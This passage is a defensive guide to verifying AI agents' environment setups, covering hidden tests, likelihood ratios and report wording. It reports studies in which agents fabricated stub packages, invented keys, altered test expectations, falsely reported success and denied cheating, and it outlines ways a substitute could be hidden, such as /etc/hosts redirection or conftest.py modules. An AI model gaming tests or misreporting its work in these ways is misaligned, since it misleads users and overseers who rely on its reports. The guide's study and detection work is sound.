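The user should base the test on the request, write it before the agent starts, and hide its inputs and answers from the agent, as DeployBench did with its verifier. A test based on what the agent installed would have passed the MISP client, but one that tried to log in to the MISP server would have failed immediately. The project's own test suite is a useful addition, but its developers wrote it to find bugs in their code, not to check whether the invoice machine reads this company's invoices.

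The test has to run on the final state, after the agent has lost access. For the invoice program, that means booting a new machine from the snapshot and letting the program start as it would in normal use. Reusing the agent's old terminal would keep any environment variables the agent had set there. The setup system in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) similarly reruns its build script in a fresh environment and restores only the runtime conditions it has recorded. If a necessary setting isn't in that record, the program will fail during the test instead of on the user's machine.

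Old results can make a broken program appear to work. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), an auditing agent checks that each environment has no leftover result files and that its start time was recorded. The invoice test can likewise begin with an empty table of totals and accept only rows written after the test starts.

The test should require a result that a toy run couldn't produce. A "processing complete" message or the mere existence of a file is too easy to get. For the invoice program, the verifier reads the totals directly from PostgreSQL and compares them with the correct ones, to the penny. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking such side effects instead of the model's account, for example by looking in a mail server's log to see whether an agent sent an email.

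The choice of invoices matters more than the number. Setup faults usually affect every invoice or every invoice of a certain kind, so the 20 should include PDFs, TIFF scans, several layouts and any foreign currencies the company uses. The test should also include at least one unreadable scan beyond the 20, which should produce an error. This would catch the edited `totals.py` described earlier, which records unreadable invoices as £0.00.

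Twenty correct totals are weaker evidence of the program's general accuracy. A program that misreads 5% of invoices would get 20 randomly chosen ones right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would have to get 59 random invoices right in a row before a tester could rule out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence.

Finally, the test itself should be checked to confirm that it passes on a setup known to work and fails on one known to be broken. *BeyondSWE* (2026) does this for programming tasks by running the relevant tests five times in each environment. For most of its tasks, the tests for the missing feature or bug must fail before the correct code is added and pass afterward, while the other tests must pass both before and after. The researchers discard tasks whose results vary between runs.

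A user can check a test by stopping PostgreSQL or removing a package on a spare copy of the machine and confirming that the test fails. If it still passes, the test isn't necessarily bad, because the program may not need that package for these invoices. Kuang and colleagues planted errors in 1,772 sets of setup instructions and kept only 1,230 after checking that the errors were valid and affected the setup.

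### When a good environment fails

A test can fail even when the setup is good, because the program has a bug that appears on every machine, the test needs a password or an online service that isn't available, or the expected answer is wrong. A static check can also fail a setup for lacking components that the user doesn't need. An expert's setup of guardrails, one of the EnvBench projects, left four imports unresolved, but five of the eight systems produced setups of the same project that passed Zhou and colleagues' check.

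*EnvPilot* sorts failures by type. It attributes crashes, missing packages and compilation errors to the environment. If the tests run to the end but some give the wrong answer, it passes the environment and attributes the failures to the code. This is a sensible first guess, but it is sometimes wrong. For example, an incompatible version of a text-recognition library could make the invoice program read an 8 as a 3, which would look like a bug in the code.

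Running the same test on a setup known to work is a better way to tell:

| Known good setup | Agent's setup | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The agent's setup works on these inputs |
| Passes | Fails | The agent's setup is faulty, or the machines differ in something else, such as a driver |
| Fails | Fails | The program, the test or a shared service is faulty, so the setup remains untested |
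| Fails | Passes | The test is unreliable, or the "good" setup isn't good |

Often there is no good setup to compare against, but the project's public test logs can sometimes be used instead. Eliseeva and colleagues say that ExecutionAgent's benchmark compares the numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests with those in the developers' own automated runs. Comparing the tests by name is safer, because two environments can fail the same number of tests without failing the same ones.

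The machine used for the test can also cause failures. During one of the MISP trials, a program left over from an earlier project was occupying port 80, so even a correctly installed server couldn't have used it. Starting each test on an otherwise empty machine avoids this.

Some failures are intermittent. If the invoice test fails once and then passes, the verifier should find out why before accepting the setup. The cause may be a database that sometimes starts after the program that needs it, in which case the user will run into the same problem.

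## Detecting substitutes for missing dependencies

Tests can also pass when a required package is missing. An agent that can't obtain the package can write a substitute with the same name that does just enough to pass them. The project's own tests are the easiest to pass this way, because the agent can read them and see which values the package should return.

### Projects that no agent can set up

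Fabricated packages are hard to count in ordinary projects, where passing tests usually mean that the setup is good. In a November 2026 study at Uppsala University, Matter avoided this problem by writing small projects whose tests need a package the agent can't legitimately obtain. If the tests pass, the agent must have fabricated the package or altered the tests. Four projects put the package out of reach in different ways:

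- flowlog's package is on a private server that requires a password.
- sentinelclaim's is on a company server that only the company's own network can reach.
- feedpin's comes from a vendor through its own channel, for example after registration.
- certpin's is on a server whose security certificate the machine doesn't trust, so the download fails.

Each project's CONTRIBUTING.md file explains where the package normally comes from. At first, no rule forbade writing a replacement, and the agents wrote one in almost every run. They tried the normal installation, and when it failed, they created a stub, a minimal module that lets the tests run without the real package's functions. Matter found this with four models, and both setup systems in the study, Repo2Run and SetupX, reported success.

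The agents did not fabricate when an honest solution was available. Matter removed components from three established projects, lark, kedro and supervision, and SetupX recovered the right ones from public sources. In a fourth project, nonebot2, Matter added a test that needed a secret key the agent couldn't find anywhere. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that returned the invented key, and it changed the test's expected answer to match.

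### Telling the agent not to do it

Matter then gave SetupX, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, a two-sentence rule. The rule prohibited writing or copying in a replacement for a missing dependency and defined the correct outcome as reporting that the environment could not be configured.

All 16 runs without the rule fabricated the package, compared with 15 of the 24 runs that had the rule in the prompt. Of the other nine, five refused and four ran out of steps. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but its size is uncertain because in a later comparison all 12 runs with the rule in the prompt fabricated the package.

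The rule was even less effective in CONTRIBUTING.md. Agents fabricated in 21 of 24 runs, and many never opened the file. When the harness showed them the file at the first step, 9 of 12 still fabricated.

SetupX saves the short explanation the model writes before each command. In one run, the agent mentioned the rule twice and then wrote the fake package anyway, calling it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". These explanations may not show why a model acted as it did. But if a setup report used the same wording, the user would have no hint that the package was fake.

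Rules had a similar partial effect on cybersecurity tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that stricter instructions reduced cheating across 22 models from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four of them.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

To test remedies separately, Matter built a simple agent, MinimalSetupAgent, with one tool for running commands and another for finishing. An agent had said that an earlier project looked like a test, so Matter gave MinimalSetupAgent more realistic versions of sentinelclaim and certpin. After each run, Matter ran the tests on the final state in a fresh container with no network access.

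The table shows how many runs out of 16 cheated, meaning that the tests passed:

| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating, in a project file | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with a rule against stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| The policy with that rule, and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
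| A rule against stand-ins in the system message, which the model always receives | 3 | 0 |
| The same direct rule, plus a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The general policy mentioned "mock or fake data" but not packages, and naming packages made a large difference. Providing the reporting tool alone had no effect because neither model ever used it.

The direct rule without a reporting tool stopped most of Qwen's cheating, but the 13 runs that didn't cheat continued to the 60-step limit without giving the user an answer. When the agent could end the run by reporting a problem, 15 of 16 runs ended with a report of failure. The agents also set up a control project that had all its dependencies in every run under every condition, and never reported a problem with it.

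In one comparison, Matter asked agents to report whether the tests passed rather than to make them pass, but the agents still fabricated in all 24 runs on the impossible projects.

These are small samples from two models and two impossible projects. No cheating in 16 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%, and Qwen's improvement from 3 to 0 could easily be chance. Matter tested the reporting tool with the direct rule only when the tool ended the run, so the effect of ending the run is unknown.

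### The same remedy in other harnesses

Matter next added the most successful combination to Repo2Run and SetupX, again with Qwen3.5-Plus and 16 runs per condition:

| Harness | Version | Tests passed (cheating) | Agent reported the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | Original | 15 | 0 |
| Repo2Run | Remedy added, with reporting as a text command | 16 | 0 |
| Repo2Run | Remedy added, with every action as a built-in tool call | 13 | 4 |
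| Repo2Run | Built-in tool calls and MinimalSetupAgent's prompt | 0 | 16 |
| SetupX | Original | 15 | 0 |
| SetupX | Remedy added, with reporting as a text command | 7 | 9 |
| SetupX | Remedy added, with every action as a built-in tool call | 0 | 16 |

One Repo2Run agent both reported the problem and fabricated the package, so that row adds up to 17.

These harnesses normally extract commands from the model's text, whereas built-in tool calls use the model's own format for requesting an action. Switching to built-in tool calls was enough in SetupX. Repo2Run's original prompt strongly emphasises passing the tests, and the harness repeats that reminder after every step. The successful version of Repo2Run had a different, shorter prompt and no reminder, so the results don't show which change helped.

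A harness should include the rule against substituting for missing dependencies in the instructions the model always receives, and the rule should name the prohibited act. The harness should also give the agent a tool for reporting that the setup is impossible, and its prompt should not suggest that passing tests matters more than an honest result.

SetupX stores repairs from earlier setups and suggests them when similar errors occur, so a fabricated package could come back as a recommended fix. Matter didn't test this, but in experiments with teams of agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Deleting a fabricated package from shared records is therefore safer than marking it as wrong.

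### How much current models differ

Matter's models are older than the best current ones, and cheating rates vary widely among current models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Several of the rates below come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

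| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model matters, but the developer's name is a poor guide, since two of Google's models are at 8.0% and 62.8%. Small differences between models mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

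These rates cover several kinds of cheating, including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate therefore doesn't measure how often it would fabricate a package it couldn't obtain. Users of any of these models still need a way to detect fabricated packages.

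### Signs of a substitute

Asking the agent whether it used a substitute is unlikely to be enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Matter could recognise fabrication because its tests could pass only if the agent fabricated something, which isn't true of tests in ordinary projects. The study leaves detection in the finished environment to future work. The method below is an inference from how Python packages work, and Matter's experiments did not test it. It distinguishes genuine packages from substitutes by whether they can be traced to their publisher or only to the agent.

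Take corvane-claimschema, the package that sentinelclaim needs. A script in the project, `ci/provision.sh`, tries to install it from `pypi.corvane.internal`, which the machine can't reach. Suppose the agent writes a package with that name in `/tmp/claimschema`, installs it with pip, and edits one test that still fails. (The folder and the edit are invented.) The verifier could find five signs:

| Sign | What the verifier finds | Possible innocent explanation |
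|---|---|---|
| No registry entry | PyPI doesn't list the package | The real package is private, so PyPI wouldn't list it either |
| No expected digest | The lockfile has no digest for it, or a different one | The user couldn't reach the company server when making the lockfile |
| Local installation source | A file that pip writes, `direct_url.json`, names `/tmp/claimschema` | Developers often install their own project from a local folder |
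| Files owned by no package | The files aren't in any archive downloaded from an approved source | Someone compiled the software on the machine |
| Changed test file | The test differs from the commit the user named | The test was out of date |

A SHA-256 digest that differs from the genuine package's is the best evidence of a substitute, because the agent can't write a package that matches the genuine digest. The other signs are reasons for the verifier to look further. The harness's log can help, since a package can't have come from a server the machine never reached.

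Checking the test files for edits has a precedent in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which tested agents on programming problems. *EvilGenie* also found that a language model was highly effective at recognising clear cases of cheating. It may therefore be worth asking a model to read any files the comparison flags, although a stub is often short enough for a person to read.

### Hiding the substitute

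An agent could remove some of these signs, deliberately or just by choosing another way to install the package.

An agent could build an archive from its own substitute code and have pip install the package by name from a local folder. pip then doesn't write `direct_url.json`, but the archive's digest still doesn't match the published package's.

An agent with root access could edit `/etc/hosts`, which can override network addresses, so that `pypi.corvane.internal` points to its own machine. It could then serve the fake package from there, and `ci/provision.sh` would appear to install it from the company. The package's digest would still be wrong, and comparing the machine's settings would reveal the edited file.

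A simpler approach is to put the substitute code in the project itself. Matter's test command, `python -m pytest -q`, lets Python import modules from the current folder. If the agent creates a folder there with the name the tests import, the tests will use it. pip will have no record of the substitute, and it won't appear in the folder for installed packages.

Comparing the project with the commit the user wrote down will show the new folder. Running `git status` on the agent's copy might not show it, because the agent could have committed the folder. The comparison would also show a fake module created in `conftest.py`, a file that pytest loads automatically.

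Every program file must match a package in the lockfile, the pinned commit or a change the user has approved, and all these versions break that rule. The agent can't avoid this check by moving the substitute, because the file still has to be somewhere on the disk.

However, the rule depends on good references. If the agent produced the lockfile during a trial setup, the lockfile may contain the substitute's digest. If nobody can get a genuine copy of corvane-claimschema, the verifier can report only that the installed copy's origin is unknown. Invented secrets are even harder to detect. The nonebot2 agent's key could have been in an environment variable, and no registry lists the correct digest of a secret, so the user would have to test the key against the real service.

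### A substitute worth keeping

The same checks would flag some useful work. In DeployBench, GPT-5.3-Codex got SILT, a key-value store from 2011, working with a 52-line compatibility header. SILT uses types that newer versions of TBB, a library for multithreaded programs, no longer have. The header, `fawnds/tbb/atomic.h`, recreates them using features of modern C++.

Wang and colleagues consider new compatibility code necessary to make SILT work, and their instructions didn't forbid agents from editing the source. But the compatibility header is much like a fabricated package, because the agent wrote it, no publisher has signed it, and it replaces something the program needs and can't find.

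TBB is public, so an agent can find out exactly what the old types did, but an agent that has never seen corvane-claimschema can only guess from the code and tests that use it. Its version might accept every insurance claim as valid. SILT also passed a test that the agent hadn't seen, though this is limited evidence because mistakes in code shared by several threads may appear only under heavy load.

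Neither difference is visible in a digest, so the user needs a written policy before the setup begins. The expectation given earlier for the invoice machine says that the agent "writes no replacement", which would probably ban the SILT header too. A more precise policy might be:

| What the agent wants to do | Decision |
|---|---|
| Run tests that already contain simulated components | Allow |
| Adapt the program to a newer version of a public library | Allow if the report lists every changed file, the user can save the changes as a patch, and a hidden functional test passes |
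| Replace a package it can't obtain | Refuse; the agent must stop and report |
| Invent a key or switch off certificate checks | Refuse |
| Change what a test expects | Ask the user first |

The first row is necessary because tests ordinarily use simulated components, called mocks. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gives the example of a payment program whose test replaces the bank with a mock. The mock simulates a network failure on the first request and approves the second, which shows whether the program tries again. Developers put such mocks in the tests, so the program still contacts the real bank in normal use, whereas a fabricated package stays in place when the program handles real payments.

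Some users may want to relax the third row. For example, a developer working on another part of sentinelclaim might accept a stub for corvane-claimschema so that the rest of the program runs. The report should then name the stub and mark the setup as PARTIAL, and the machine should not process real claims.

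## A worked check of one setup report

The AdaLoRA run is a good one to check in full because its published account covers both what the agent did and why the setup failed. *AdaLoRA* (2023) describes a method of adapting language models by training few parameters. The method's two main components are a compact way of representing those parameters and a procedure that gives more of them to the parts of the model that need them most.

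The agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, read the paper and the code and created a Python environment. It installed PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with GPU support, and then the project's own library, loralib. It reported SUCCESS once loralib passed a smoke test on a toy model.

The project keeps loralib and the experiments in separate folders, and its main install command sets up only loralib. An agent could run that command correctly and still leave out something the experiments need.

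The hidden verifier ran `run_glue.py`, the project's script for language-understanding experiments, with 64 training examples and three training steps. To pass, the script had to use both AdaLoRA components and write new output files, including `rank_pattern.json`, which comes from the procedure that distributes the parameters. The script stopped because Python couldn't find `huggingface_hub`, a library for downloading models and data.

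### Every check in order

The claims below are reconstructed from what Wang and colleagues told agents to report. DeployBench didn't test signatures, file digests or rebuilds, so the table supposes those checks all succeed. "Published" marks a result from the paper, "implied" marks one that follows from it, and "supposed" marks one invented for illustration.

| Claim | Evidence | Result | What follows |
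|---|---|---|---|
| "The smoke test passes" | The harness's log | It passed (published) | The claim is true, but the test used only loralib and a toy model |
| "These packages are installed" | The disk, compared with the agent's own list | Match (supposed) | The list is accurate but may be incomplete |
| "All dependencies are installed" | The disk, compared with a list made from the experiment's requirements | huggingface_hub is missing (implied) | Reject the setup |
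| "Every download arrived intact" | File digests, compared with fresh downloads | Match (supposed) | The installed files are the ones the registry offers |
| "The packages are genuine" | Provenance records | Valid where they exist (supposed) | Those packages have the expected origin, and the others' origin is unknown |
| "Anyone can repeat this setup" | Two rebuilds from the agent's commands | Match (supposed) | The commands are complete, and both new machines lack huggingface_hub too |
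| "The environment is ready" | The shortened experiment | It stops with an error (published) | The SUCCESS report is false |
| "I replaced no packages" | A search for files that no package owns | Only the agent's test and report (supposed) | The agent probably overlooked the package and didn't fake it |

Six of the eight checks pass, but the machine can't start the experiment. A verifier in a hurry would have stopped at the missing package, because passing the later checks in the table couldn't make the setup work.

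The error message shows only the first package that Python failed to find. After huggingface_hub is installed, the script might still stop at another missing package, so the verifier has to rerun the whole shortened experiment.

### Two lists of packages

Comparing a machine with a manifest is a subtraction:

missing packages = packages on the list − packages on the machine

If the list is the output of `pip freeze`, which the agent's instructions called for, the answer is always zero.

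| Package | Agent's list | List made from the experiment | On the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| loralib | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| huggingface_hub | No | Yes | No |

To make the more useful list, the user starts from `run_glue.py` and works out what it imports. The script depends on Hugging Face's software for running language models, whose main library is Transformers. The *Transformers documentation* describes huggingface_hub as a dependency of that library, so a tool that resolves dependencies would add huggingface_hub to the lockfile even if the user had never heard of it.

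The user has to base the list on the experiment, as well as fix it beforehand. A user who based it on the project's main installation command could have left out huggingface_hub too, and the machine would still have matched the list.

### How much a passed check is worth

A check is useful if working setups pass it more often than broken ones do. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = share of working setups that pass ÷ share of failed setups that pass

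The ratio tells you how to update the odds, meaning the number of working setups for each failed one. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

In DeployBench, 74 runs succeeded and 181 failed, so the odds before any check were 74 to 181, or a 29% chance of success. The generic search for errors caught 82 of the failures and let 99 through. All 74 successes passed it, since the benchmark counts a run as a success only if it passes every check. The ratio is:

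(74 ÷ 74) ÷ (99 ÷ 181) ≈ 1.83

Multiplying 74/181 by 1.83 gives odds of 74 to 99. Of the 173 runs that passed the generic search, 74 (43%) had succeeded, so a setup with no obvious errors was still more likely to be broken than working. The AdaLoRA run seems to have been one of the 99 failed runs, because Wang and colleagues credit the task-specific check with finding the missing package.

The agent's own report can also be treated as a check. Among the runs that the agent ended itself, at most 58 of the 59 working setups came with a SUCCESS report, as did 60 of the 102 broken ones. A SUCCESS report was therefore at most 1.67 times as likely for a working setup as for a broken one.

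Asking another AI agent to verify the work was only slightly better in two other studies. In *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents, the verifying agents rejected 6.6% of good work and accepted 49.4% of bad work. In the retail tasks of *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier rejected 16 of 92 correct results and 83 of 137 incorrect ones.

Much higher ratios are possible. In *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs that inspect the records an agent changed in services such as Slack.

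| Check | Good results that pass | Bad results that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS report, when the agent ended the run itself | At most 98% | 59% | At most 1.7 |
| DeployBench's generic error search | 100% | 55% | 1.8 |
| Verifying agents in *TeamBench* | 93% | 49% | 1.9 |
| Verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | 83% | 39% | 2.1 |
| Programs written by DeepSeek Flash in *AgentProofBench* | 90% | 2% | 43 |

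Medical researchers use the same ratio for diagnostic tests. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale in which a ratio between 1 and 2 changes the probability very little and one above 10 is often conclusive.

The ratio of 43 is probably too high, because Ning and colleagues created the bad results by introducing particular faults. But when the same model judged the results afresh, with the same access to the records, it accepted every good result and 5% of the bad ones, for a ratio of 19. Access to the final state may matter more than whether a program or a model judges the results.

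None of these ratios is fixed for a given check. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* makes the same point about medical tests, whose ratios vary with the setting and with earlier tests. The result also depends on the starting odds. If 90% of setups work, a ratio of 1.83 raises the probability that this one works to only 94%.

### Combining checks

You can multiply the ratios of several checks only if their errors are independent among working setups and among broken ones. Passing one search of the log for errors raises the chance of success from 29% to 43%. Repeating the same search leaves it at 43%, because every setup that passed once will pass again. Multiplying by the ratio twice would wrongly give 58%.

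The safer method is to count how many broken setups pass each check in turn. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this. It had seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, write or repair the configuration for running services, and they succeeded in 639 of 952 attempts.

| Checks passed so far | Working | Broken | Share that work | Ratio for the latest check |
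|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 639 | 313 | 67% | |
| The software builds | 639 | 261 | 71% | 1.2 |
| The services become ready and stay ready | 639 | 151 | 81% | 1.7 |
| The services respond correctly | 639 | 54 | 92% | 2.8 |

The remaining 54 broke some other written requirement, such as the number of copies of a service or the ban on storing passwords as plain text. Testing behaviour was the most informative of the three checks, even though the easier failures had already been removed, and the user could learn very little from a successful build.

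### Why provenance leaves the odds of success unchanged

Suppose 290 of 1,000 setups work, and 80% of working setups and 80% of failed ones pass a provenance check. Then 232 working setups and 568 failed ones pass, so 29% of the setups that pass work, the same share as before the check. The likelihood ratio is 1, so passing is no evidence of whether the task will succeed.

The same check can be excellent evidence of origin. Suppose it passes 95% of genuine packages and 1% of counterfeits, so a genuine package is 95 times as likely to pass. If one package in 100 is counterfeit, only about one in 9,400 packages that pass will be counterfeit.

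These percentages are invented, and DeployBench doesn't report real ones. The true ratio for task success may differ slightly from 1, since a counterfeit package might also break the program. But on the AdaLoRA machine, a valid signature on PyTorch probably doesn't make huggingface_hub any more likely to be installed. A functional test has the opposite limitation, because a copy of PyTorch with a password stealer added could still train the model.

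### Which checks to use where

Publisher checks come before installation because a malicious package can run code while it installs. After that, it makes sense to start with the checks that take little effort and are likely to expose a fault. The table lists the checks in the order to run them.

| Check | Throwaway sandbox | Shared research machine | Production server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down expectations | One sentence about the result | Package list and shortened experiment | The same, plus settings and security rules, with a second person's approval |
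| Check publishers | Skip | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuild without the agent | Skip | If other people must repeat the work | Always, and use the rebuilt machine |
| Compare packages | Only if the task fails | Yes | Yes, along with all files and settings |
| Look for stand-ins and edited code | Only if someone will rely on the output | Yes | Yes |
| Run the requested task | Yes | On a short version of the real experiment | On hidden inputs, after a restart |
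| Repeat the checks | No | After upgrades | After every change |

A sandbox is throwaway only if it holds no passwords or private data and can't reach anything that does. For a throwaway sandbox, the standard in *EnvPilot* is good enough. The tests must run to the end and print a summary such as "5 passed, 2 failed". Installing packages without running any tests is a failure. If you plan to publish a result from the sandbox, it counts as a research machine.

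On a shared research machine, the agent should work in its own container or virtual machine so it can't change other people's software. The AdaLoRA setup is one such case. Comparing its packages would have taken seconds and found the fault before anyone loaded a model.

For a production server, Ding and colleagues' grading procedure is a good model. They collect only the configuration files that the task calls for, delete the agent's live environment, and rebuild everything in a fresh one before running hidden tests. A service that the agent started by hand but never wrote into the configuration will be missing after the rebuild. They also submitted a service whose health check tested nothing, and it passed the readiness check, which shows why the behaviour test is necessary.

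A person should probably stay involved too. One engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 completed 23 of 25 FDE-Bench tasks, compared with 18 for the model alone. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison included only one engineer, who had better tools than the model had.

### When to reject a setup

On a research machine or production server, reject the setup if:

- a required package is missing or has the wrong version
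- a package's provenance names an unexpected publisher
- the agent replaced a package without approval
- the requested task fails on this machine but works on a known good one

The user should look more closely at a package without provenance or an image digest that differs after a rebuild, but neither is a reason by itself to reject the setup. On a production server, the user should also hold back any setup with an unanswered question about a package that handles passwords or runs as root.

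An AI verifier's objection should lead to a test, not an automatic rejection. In the retail tasks, 16 of its 99 rejections were wrong. A wrong rejection can do damage if the agent then changes things that already worked. Ning and colleagues describe a checking program that rejected correct work because it still checked for an outdated identity, and the work then became incorrect. The verifier should therefore save a snapshot of the rejected machine before the agent tries again.

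### Wording the verdict

A verdict needs at least three possible outcomes: accepted, rejected and undetermined. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that judge agents' work, separates a valid FAIL from cases where the program returned no usable decision. If the graphics processor was unavailable when the verifier tried to run the AdaLoRA experiment, the verdict is undetermined rather than rejected, because the verifier couldn't test the setup.

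The verdict should identify the machine and the expectations, state what the verifier ran and what happened, and list what remains unchecked. For the AdaLoRA run, it could read:

> The setup is REJECTED for the CoLA experiment. On snapshot 14, run_glue.py stopped because Python could not find huggingface_hub, which is on the package list of 3 March. The agent's own test of loralib passed. I have not tested anything the script would do after that error.

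(CoLA is the set of sentences that the shortened experiment uses. The snapshot number, the dates and the package counts are invented.) If the agent then fixed the setup and it passed, the verdict would be:

> The setup is ACCEPTED for a short CoLA run. On snapshot 15, run_glue.py completed three training steps on 64 examples, used the graphics processor and wrote a new rank_pattern.json. All 63 packages match the 3 March list. I confirmed the publishers of 22 packages and could not confirm those of the other 41. I have not tested full-length training, the paper's accuracy figures, or the summarisation and question-answering experiments.

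"Setup verified" would be shorter, but a colleague could take it to cover the paper's accuracy figures, which three training steps can't reproduce.

If the verifier checked only a sample, the verdict should give the sample size and the total, as in "I checked 5 of 40 claims and found no errors," so the reader can see how little evidence the check provides. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer who checks five at random. The chance that the reviewer misses both errors is 35/40 × 34/39, or 76%. An error-free document always passes, so a pass favors an error-free document over one with two errors by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.
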